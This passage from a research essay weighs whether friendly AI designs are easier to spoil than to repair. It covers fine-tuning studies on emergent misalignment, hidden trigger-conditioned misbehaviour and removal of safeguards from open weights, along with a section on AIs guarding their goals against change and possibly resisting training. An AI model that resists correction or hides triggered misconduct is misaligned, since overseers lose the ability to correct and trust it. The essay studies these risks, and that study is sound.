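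### Detachable goals and entangled values

If an AI's goals sit in one module with clean connections to everything else, someone can spoil a friendly design by replacing that module, and the AI keeps all its abilities. But someone who has a friendly module can repair the AI just as quickly. A detachable module therefore doesn't by itself make spoiling easier than repairing. The only obstacle for a repairer without a friendly module is not knowing how to build one.

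Values could instead be integrated throughout the system, so that the AI uses the same knowledge to understand people and to care about them. Goertzel and Pitt favoured something like this. The first of their nine methods is to engineer an AGI's ability to acquire "integrated ethical knowledge", and the second is to teach it ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development. If the integration is deep enough, anyone who removes the values will also make the system less capable. This would protect an open-source design without requiring secrecy.

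Entanglement would protect bad values just as well. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare this to people, whose minds limit which values they can take on. Most members of cults eventually leave, despite strenuous efforts to indoctrinate them. Some researchers have argued that therapy for psychopaths doesn't work and may make them more dangerous, because it improves the social skills they use to manipulate others, though Sotala and Yampolskiy also note a more optimistic opinion. An attempt to repair an unfriendly AI by teaching it about human values could fail similarly, if the AI learned to imitate those values convincingly without adopting them.

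| How the design holds its values | Cost of spoiling | Cost of repair with a friendly design to copy | Cost of repair without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a detachable module | Low | Low | High |
| Entangled with its abilities | High, if capability must survive | High | Very high |

The asymmetry is therefore largest when a design's goals are detachable and nobody has published friendly goals. The early writers mostly had detachable goals in mind. A trained model could resemble either row, and some of its values could fit one row while others fit the other.

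An unfriendly AI might also contain much of what the repairer needs. A capable system has to predict people, so it must know a lot about what they want, and the repairer may only have to connect that knowledge to the system's goals. This is probably the best reason to think *R* is lower than the early writers assumed. But the right connection is hard to make. Hibbard's proposal to train machines on happy faces and voices was one attempt, and Yudkowsky's example of microscopic mannequins illustrates how it could attach the goal to the wrong thing.

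### Spoiling, redirecting and reversing

So far "unfriendly" has covered every bad result, but a recipient may want a particular one. He may only break the friendliness, which leaves the AI indifferent to people. He may redirect the AI to serve himself. Or he may reverse the friendliness, so that the AI pursues what people most want to avoid.

Breaking an AI's friendliness takes the least skill, because any unfriendly outcome will do. It is also the least useful result for a malicious recipient of the design, since an indifferent AI is as dangerous to him as to anyone else. Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 that anyone who built an AI for selfish ends without mastering how to give it goals would be committing suicide, because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said".

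Redirecting a friendly design to serve one person takes more precision than breaking it. One commenter on the forum post *My true rejection* argued that maximising one man's utility isn't much easier to specify than maximising everyone's, because the hard part is defining "maximise utility" in a stable way. Another thought it was quite a bit easier, though not in proportion to the number of people.

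For someone starting from nothing, the first commenter may well be right, in which case a would-be dictator faces nearly the whole problem of friendliness. But if he downloads a finished friendly design, its makers have already solved the hard part, and he may only need to change whose interests it serves. Yudkowsky argues that anyone able to give an AI any set of values could give it fair ones. The argument also works in reverse, because a method that reliably gives an AI fair values probably includes most of what is needed to give it selfish ones. An indifferent design would not give him this head start. Of the three outcomes, redirection gives the strongest reason to keep a finished friendly design closed, because it is useful to the recipient and much easier with the design than without it.

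How easily someone could make a friendly design serve only themselves depends on how the design identifies the people it serves. If it contains a list of beneficiaries, that person can edit the list. If it derives its values from what human minds have in common, as Yudkowsky intended, there may be no list to edit, and they might have to rebuild much of the goal system to replace that shared basis with their own wishes.

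A friendly design may be more vulnerable to reversal than an indifferent one, because an AI needs to know what people value to torment them effectively. A small change to the goal of settling a mathematical conjecture wouldn't produce cruelty, but reversing a single sign might be enough if the AI's goal contains a full and accurate account of human values.

The software developer made a related argument about honest mistakes, claiming that the "true monsters" lie close to friendly AI. In one of the post's examples, an AI that truly loves humanity decides that people should be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that keeps them intensely happy until they die. In another, an AI cuts a person's brain apart because the two hemispheres have slightly different desires. The developer concluded that trying to make an AI friendly could be more dangerous than not trying. That depends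 on how often such attempts narrowly fail, and nobody has a good estimate. One commenter thought that people were nowhere near reliable enough to come that close, and were much more likely to build an AI that simply killed everyone.

### An AI that guards its goals

A friendly AI might refuse to let anyone change it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, argued that some behaviours, including acquiring resources and staying in existence, are useful for almost any goal. The 2013 discussion, citing him, points out that protecting one's goals is also useful, because an AI whose goals changed would be less likely to achieve its original ones.

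Yudkowsky made a more optimistic version of this argument in 2001, with Gandhi as his example. Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but he cared about people and knew that they would be hurt if he did, so he had no reason to. Yudkowsky thought that a friendly AI with full access to its own code would keep its goals friendly for the same reason. He therefore saw no point in trying to lock the goal system against an AI that understood it.

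This could protect a running system quite well. A friendly AI that had copies on many machines and understood what an intruder was trying to do would be very hard to sabotage. But an unfriendly AI has the same reason to resist repair, so the effect raises *R* as well as *S*.

It may even raise *R* more. Yudkowsky wanted a young friendly AI to treat its goals as possibly mistaken, and to take its programmers' statements as evidence about what those goals should be. This would let the programmers correct the AI, but it would also let an impostor who convinced the AI that he was its programmer feed it false corrections. Yudkowsky expected this weakness to disappear as the AI matured, since a mature friendly AI would believe a programmer no more readily than anyone else. An unfriendly AI whose makers didn't plan for correction might never have the weakness.

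A downloaded design can't resist changes to its goals until someone runs it. The holder can edit the goals before switching the system on, and it will then guard the goals he gave it. If the result disappoints him, he can delete it and start again from the original as many times as he likes. Someone repairing an unfriendly design has the same freedom if he has not yet run it. So when people are exchanging files, goal-guarding has little bearing on whether spoiling a friendly design is easier than repairing an unfriendly one.

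There are exceptions. Not every AI has goals of the kind Omohundro's argument requires, and several people in the 2013 discussion doubted that a loose collection of heuristics would protect anything consistently. A holder who doesn't understand the design may need the AI's help to change it, and would have to run it to ask. Training also requires running the model, so a model could in principle behave in a way that limits how much training changes it. Neither possibility would stop a skilled editor who knew which part of the file to change.

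### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

An AI design is dangerous to keep if one small change to it would lead to an outcome worse than extinction. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposed keeping advanced AI designs as far as possible from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

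Suppose that programmers manage to write down *V*, a function that scores every possible future exactly according to human values. An AI that maximises *V* produces the best future it can, but changing one sign in its program, so that it maximises −*V*, would make it produce the worst. A programming slip or a cosmic ray striking a badly protected memory chip could flip that sign. An AI that maximises *V* is also open to extortion, because *V* identifies the worst possible future, which an adversary could threaten to bring about.

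An obvious patch is to add a decoy. The programmers give the AI the goal *V* + *W*, where *W* scores one harmless event as the worst thing that could happen. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips.

Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because an intelligent AI would delete *W* when it designed its successor. The event is very unlikely unless somebody uses it as a threat or the sign flips, and both dangers exist only because *W* is part of the goal. An AI that badly wants to prevent the event would therefore remove *W*. The programmers could instead choose an event that nobody minds and that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting *W* wouldn't prevent it. They would then have to weight *W* carefully,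 or the AI might put all its effort into preventing the event and neglect *V*.

He prefers to leave *V* out altogether. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. If people trained it on labelled examples, they would give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". The AI would then lack the information to work out which futures people would find worse than death, and reversing the sign of its goal wouldn't direct it towards any of them.

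Yudkowsky accepts that this doesn't keep the design away from ordinary catastrophe, because anything powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from something that destroys it. A calculator that gives 34 is similarly close to one that gives −34, and engineers deal with this by preventing the error. He thinks the worst outcomes deserve the extra precaution because they are so much worse than ordinary catastrophe, and occupy so little of the space of possible designs that it is feasible to avoid every design near them.

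He had accidents and extortion in mind, and the proposal is weaker against a malicious person who has the file. That person can put back what the designers left out if he can get an account of human values from somewhere else. Separation makes him do that work, but it does little to stop him from redirecting the AI, since a system that carries out whatever tasks its operators approve will do so for a new operator too. Another drawback is that an AI with no full account of human values can't do what Yudkowsky wanted from a friendly AI in 2001, which was to act well even when all its programmers were wrong. And if the designers trained it on a large part of everything people have written, its training data will include a great deal about what people dread, whatever the designers left out of its goals.

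## Experiments on changing trained models in each direction

The early writers argued about designs that nobody had built. Researchers can now take a working model, train it towards good or bad conduct, and record how much data each change takes. Bengio and colleagues report that people who have a model's weights can disable its safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples, and this result is not disputed. But the claim that a friendly design is easier to spoil than to build also requires that training a model to behave well be much harder, and the evidence for that is mixed.

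### Why a little training might undo a lot

Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect later training to undo alignment easily.

Their argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, an ideal code needs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to record that word, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and nearly 7 bits at 1%. Training reduces the total number of bits needed to record the training data, so a trained model is in effect a way of compressing that data.

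Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible text. They assume that a model captures the tree only down to a certain depth, because it has too few parameters to fit everything perfectly. When the model learns from several datasets, the weight of each branch is averaged across them in proportion to their size. The pretraining dataset is far larger than the alignment dataset, so it dominates the average.

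Now somebody fine-tunes the model on a third dataset, much smaller than either. The model's fit to both of the earlier datasets gets worse, but by different amounts. The theorem is roughly that

(size of pretraining data) × (its loss of fit) ≈ (size of alignment data) × (its loss of fit).

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

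The figure of 10,000 is not a forecast. The theorem holds only up to a constant factor, and it assumes that the frequencies of different texts follow a particular statistical pattern. It also assumes that the model compresses all three datasets at once, although developers train on them one after another.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea on three base models, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B (7B means 7 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each model on a dataset and saved three copies during training. Then they trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. The training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons. The table shows the differences.

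| Base model | Alpaca (following instructions) | TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | BeaverTails (safe answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 10–41% | 0.1–26% | 1–3% |
| Llama2-13B | 10–28% | 6–33% | 0.3–6% |
| Llama3-8B | 1–42% | 3–21% | 3–21% |

Training loss is very consistently lower going backwards, but the gap is mostly small on the safety data, where six of the nine comparisons differ by less than 3%. The loss could also be lower just because the earlier copies gave more predictable answers, and it doesn't measure how many examples it would take to move a model from one state to the other.

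A second experiment is closer to what someone trying to spoil a friendly model would do. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. The good examples were positive film reviews in one version and safe answers in the other. Models trained on more good examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the bad training and ended up lower. Most of the fall came early, and scores levelled off as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

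This is bad news for developers who hope that more safety training will make a released model hard to spoil. But the theorem applies whether the trained behaviour is good or bad. It predicts that a model will drift back towards whatever made up most of its training, and alignment is easy to undo only because developers add a small amount of alignment training at the end.

### The same drift from a bad starting point

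If that reading is right, a model with a thin layer of bad training should drift back towards decent behaviour just as easily. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested both directions in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*.

In their theory, each step of fine-tuning changes a model's probability of giving an acceptable answer through two forces. The driving force comes from the new training data. The rebound force comes from the model's current state, and in the simplest case it is

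−*a* × *N*<sub>good</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *N*<sub>bad</sub>,

where *a* is the current probability of an acceptable answer, and the two *N*s measure how narrow, or repetitive, the model's good and bad answers are. If both kinds are equally narrow, this reduces to *N*(1 − 2*a*). A model that behaves well 90% of the time then has a rebound of −0.8*N*, and one that behaves badly 90% of the time has a rebound of +0.8*N*. Bad conduct is exactly as unstable as good conduct.

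Huang and colleagues tested changes in both directions on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Safety scores fell quickly when they trained safe models on unsafe answers. The rate of misaligned replies also fell steeply, within a few training steps, when they trained misaligned models on ordinary answers.

The narrowness term suggests that developers might protect a model somewhat against careless fine-tuning by making their safety examples more varied. Huang and colleagues made four versions of a safety dataset, ranging from answers that all followed a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the repetitive versions lost their safety faster, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. A careless firm does roughly the same thing when it adapts a model to its own business. The theory covers only short fine-tuning runs on limited data, though,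 and Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

### Narrow bad training and broad bad conduct

*Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) gives surprising evidence that good conduct is easy to spoil. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same requests didn't have this effect.

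*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that it extended well beyond code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every set produced broad misalignment. One model trained only on the bad car advice answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model had no examples of the bad behaviour to copy.

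To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recurring patterns, or features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including villains. In their view, insecure code is the sort of thing a villain would write, so training on it makes the model imitate villains in other ways too.

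Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues have since found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the text behind these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

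This supports a worry from the older debate. The people who trained these models hadn't described malice to them or developed a theory of it, because the models had already learned malice from the pretraining data. But the same data contain many decent characters, which someone trying to repair a model can use.

### Repair with about a hundred examples

Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had been spoiled by training on 6,000 insecure code answers and trained it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on good health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned after 35 steps, even though the original problem had nothing to do with health. They call this recovery "emergent re-alignment".

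The repair took about a fiftieth as many examples as the damage. If the modification asymmetry were a general law, repair should have needed more examples than damage. The comparison is biased toward repair, because nobody had shown that all 6,000 bad examples were needed to spoil the model. In another test, 1,500 pieces of subtly bad health advice caused mild misalignment even when mixed with 4,500 good ones. Still, nothing here suggests that repair takes much more data than damage.

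Researchers have repeated the repair on several open models this year. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) crossed twelve kinds of bad training with twelve kinds of good training on Qwen2.5-14B, and ran similar tests on a Llama and an OLMo model. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not the good data resembled the bad. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which also used Qwen2.5-14B, 40 good examples were enough to greatly reduce misalignment. A second round of bad training could misalign the repaired model again, although it appeared to have no effect until the researchers controlled for differences between the datasets.

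*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and found that many of the repairs were only partial. Some also did harm. One cut Llama 3.1's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8, which fails the condition that changes in both directions should leave the model about as capable as before. Gemma 2 kept its usefulness, but most methods did little to make it safer.

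A repaired model can also keep some misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, far more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, which made the questions resemble the bad training data, the rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. A rate that low may not matter in a chatbot, but it could in a system that takes millions of actions.

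Mixing the good and bad examples in one dataset produced a much larger hidden effect. With 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation, GPT-4o still looked almost perfectly well behaved on the standard questions, but 25% of its answers were misaligned when the format resembled code. In a smaller demonstration, the researchers trained it on recipes in which every fish dish, and no other dish, contained poison. It gave normal replies to someone bored on a road trip but sometimes gave malicious ones to someone bored on a fishing trip. Someone trying to repair a model without knowing what the bad data looked like might never ask a question that reveals the problem. Whoever spoiled the model does know, so there is an asymmetry, but it is in information rather than in the amount of training needed.

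Easy repair also helps only people who want it. A firm that has damaged its model by accident can repair it with little effort if it notices the damage. Someone who spoiled a model deliberately has no reason to repair it, and nobody else can repair their copy. The argument about malicious recipients would still hold even if repair were as easy as damage, because it requires only that damage be easy.

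### Restoring good conduct and creating it

GPT-4o already behaved well before researchers trained it on insecure code. OpenAI had put a lot of effort into that, and a short run of bad training may have left most of the work intact. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much effort it takes to restore good behavior, whereas the old argument was about making a capable system friendly when it never had been.

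Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring the difference. They put base models with no previous safety training through three stages: good training, then bad, then good again. For the third stage they chose copies whose scores had fallen back to about where they began, so the first stage no longer showed in their behaviour. These models learned good conduct faster the second time, and the longer the first stage had lasted, the faster they learned. So an experiment that restores a once-aligned model will underestimate how much training it takes to align a new one.

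The effect also occurs in the other direction. A misaligned model that good training had apparently corrected began misbehaving again after only a few steps of further bad training. Two downloaded models could therefore give identical answers but differ greatly in how easily someone could spoil them, depending on earlier training that the person downloading them may not know about.

The repairers in these experiments also had a well-behaved model to copy. Wang and colleagues used good answers from GPT-4o itself, Dubiński and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4.1, and Huang and colleagues took their safe answers from Qwen3-8B. All of them therefore already held a friendly design, and under the earlier argument repair should be easy in that case. The experiments provide little evidence about how hard repair would be for the first developer to attempt it, or for a system so far beyond existing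 models that nobody has a good one to learn from.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is about creating good conduct rather than restoring it. The researchers added text about well-behaved AI to one model's pretraining data, then gave it the same post-training as an ordinary model. It gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This fits the theory of Ji and colleagues, since good conduct learned from the bulk of the data should be harder to remove than good conduct added at the end. However, the good conduct only had to survive ordinary post-training, which is an easier test than a deliberate attempt to remove it.

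More surprisingly, a model in the same experiment whose pretraining included extra text about *misbehaving* AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training. This may be because a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of it. Adding such text in other ways did cause lasting harm, so it doesn't reliably help. But it doesn't reliably make a model harder to repair either, contrary to what the asymmetry would suggest.

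None of these experiments measures what it would take to make a highly capable model good after it has pursued bad goals throughout its training. Testing the asymmetry would require that comparison, and there is no obvious safe way to run it on the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Losing refusals and losing values

A model can lose its refusals and still behave well in most other ways, so the ease of removing refusals doesn't prove that good values are fragile, though people often cite it as proof. For internal tests, OpenAI keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are trained to answer every request. Wang and colleagues found that the helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 7% of their test questions. These answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, which is a serious fault but not general malice. Emergent misalignment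 can damage a model's conduct without removing its refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the spoiled model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, while its handling of harmful questions hardly changed.

| Model | Harmful requests | Innocent questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, helpful-only | Complies | Mostly good answers, 7% misaligned |
| GPT-4o, helpful-only, after training on bad advice | Complies | Broadly misaligned |
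| Qwen2.5-14B after emergent misalignment | Much as before | Misaligned |

A fraudster or would-be poisoner wants the first kind of model, not an assistant that gives him malicious advice when he asks about his car. There is very strong evidence that it is easy to turn a trained model into the first kind. This supports the argument about malicious users, but it is weak evidence about an AI with goals of its own.

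The tests for misalignment also have limits. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. They did not count a mere wish for more power, because they considered it undesirable but not malicious. Yet such a wish is close to what people who fear a loss of control would most like to know about. Many other papers rely on just eight questions from Betley and colleagues. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured different kinds of behaviour separately and found two fine-tuned models that scored zero on those questions, although one had shifted by 0.18 on a measure of discrimination and the other by 0.31 on a measure of deception. The eight-question score is an absolute rate and the others are changes from the original model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a score of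 zero doesn't establish that a repair has worked.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a developer can't stop people from changing a model's willingness to help, it could try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge, for example by training the finished model to forget it. So far the effects of this "unlearning" haven't lasted. Tse and colleagues report that it has tended to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods resist hostile fine-tuning for several hundred steps.

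O'Brien and colleagues instead kept knowledge of biological threats out from the start by removing related text from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). The strictest version of the filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the training run's total computing power.

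The researchers measured the result with a public test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% on its four-option questions, so they used harder versions, including one in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. They did as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge.

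The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't bring back any of the knowledge, though it quickly weakened a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. So filtering should protect well against carelessness.

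Its protection against a determined attacker is harder to judge. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who could do that could easily train for longer. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle. The harmless stand-in data and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous set would probably be harder to put together. The filtered models could also use information they had never learned when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding the scrambling method helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

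More basically, filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for character. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes doesn't depend on any particular facts. A model may even need to know what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it. If they are right, filtering can make a spoiled model less useful to a criminal without making it harder to spoil.

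Two newer papers strengthen the method, both using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which preserved more of the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering became more effective as models grew. For their largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability took about 7,000 times as much computing power as without the filter. *DETER* (2026) also trains models against medical knowledge during pretraining. Combining this with filtering made the knowledge harder to put back later. The largest model tested had only about a billion parameters, however, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in large models or for dangerous knowledge.

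Removing only some of the biology from a model's training data may achieve very little. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biological text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction, and found no substantial difference in the two models' performance on biology.

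### Making a model worse before releasing it

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and ask how bad the result would be. Earlier open releases usually included figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests, but these are of little use once strangers can change the model. Wallace and colleagues instead made deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and kept them private. They imagined an attacker with good technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch. One version no longer refused anything, and others were trained further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

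OpenAI tested whether a version of gpt-oss trained to be more harmful would reach the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. It compared this version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had already judged to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two models did about equally well on outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit organisation.

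Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. There was hardly any gain in hacking. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed through general weaknesses such as managing its time badly. Neither it nor o3 could break into a simulated computer network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

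Wallace and colleagues also estimated the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the release would make possible beyond what people could already do with other open models. The worsened gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, but not by much. On the SecureBio tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when both had a browser. The researchers hadn't given the rival models the same hostile training, so the real gap was probably smaller. They concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible, and OpenAI released the model.

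This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it can only put a lower bound on the danger. Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small training set and simple tools, and they noted that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents that had been filtered out. Better fine-tuning methods will also appear after the release.

Judging each release by what it adds can also miss cumulative risk. Each model in a series could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet together they could pass a level that no developer would have accepted in a single step. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend assessing absolute risk as well. They also expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach the High level. A developer whose model reached that level could no longer cite a worst-case test as a reason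 to release it. The developer would need a safeguard that still works when strangers can modify the model, and no one has yet demonstrated one that keeps a model refusing harmful requests.

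## Whether release helps attackers more than defenders

A determined person can strip a released model of its safeguards, so the harm from a release depends on what people can do with an unrestricted copy. Attackers and defenders both get that copy, and advocates of open models say that defenders gain at least as much from it. This seems roughly true of some dangers and false of others. Much depends on how quickly people can fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

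### What decides the balance

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released the model in stages and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for immediate release, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders can't prepare for an attack they haven't studied. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was pointless.

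Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons about software flaws apply to AI research in general. They set out what determines whether published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

An attacker gains nothing from a publication if he would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from another attacker. He also gains nothing if he never reads the research, doesn't understand it, or lacks the money and further knowledge that an attack requires. Publication therefore matters most to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

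Who falls into the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong researchers who had nearly found it. Code helps weaker researchers, and weights help people who could not have paid for training. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who could improve a model but not build one, falls into the zone for weights.

Defenders, too, benefit only from knowledge that is new to them and that they can use. But they then have to turn it into protection, so the benefit also depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every affected building by hand. Locksmiths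 called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where people routinely publish weaknesses. That is usually sensible because software is much easier to repair than locks.

### Software flaws and viruses

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders if the software's maker has had time to fix it first. The maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker might well discover one without reading about it.

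A method for making a dangerous virus is close to the opposite case. The equivalent of a patch is a vaccine or a treatment, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote. Knowing how to make a weapon also may not help anyone defend against it. Their example is the blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge, which would help a country build a bomb but wouldn't help anyone build a better bunker.

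Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be harder to fix than software flaws, because the misuses exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't just stop recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion covers only security, since they left out all other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

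Since then AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, the field where disclosure has worked best. That success may not carry over to open models, because releasing a model that finds flaws is quite different from disclosing a flaw. Someone who discloses a flaw can first warn the maker of the affected program, but releasing a flaw-finding model gives everyone the means to find flaws that nobody has reported yet, so there is no particular maker to warn. To follow the practice of security researchers, a model's developer would have to give it to defenders early and wait while they found and fixed the flaws it could detect.

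### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for assessing the marginal risk of a release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The table shows them applied to two threats.

| Step | Software flaws | Dangerous viruses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | A criminal finds a flaw in a browser and steals files | A novice makes a virus and infects people |
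| 2. Existing risk without open models | Skilled attackers already find flaws | Much of the science is public, but few people can do the laboratory work |
| 3. Existing defences | Patches and automatic updates | Vaccines and treatments for some viruses, none for others |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | How often the model builds a working attack, compared with attackers' existing tools | How often novices succeed in a laboratory with and without the model |
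| 5. Difficulty of defending against the added risk | Usually low, except on machines that nobody updates | High |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | How many flaws lead to real attacks | Whether results from harmless tasks and older models still hold |

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, including for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought people often disagreed because studies covered different steps in assessing that risk. For example, a researcher can show that a model gives accurate advice about viruses without contradicting a critic who says the same advice is in the library.

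A developer can abuse the test by counting other people's releases as risk that would exist anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore whether somebody else will soon publish the same thing and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five laboratories have similar models, and each releases its own because the other four are about to. Each is right that its own release adds little, but together they create the whole risk. But if four of them go ahead regardless, the fifth achieves almost nothing by holding back.

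### The dispute over GLM-5.3

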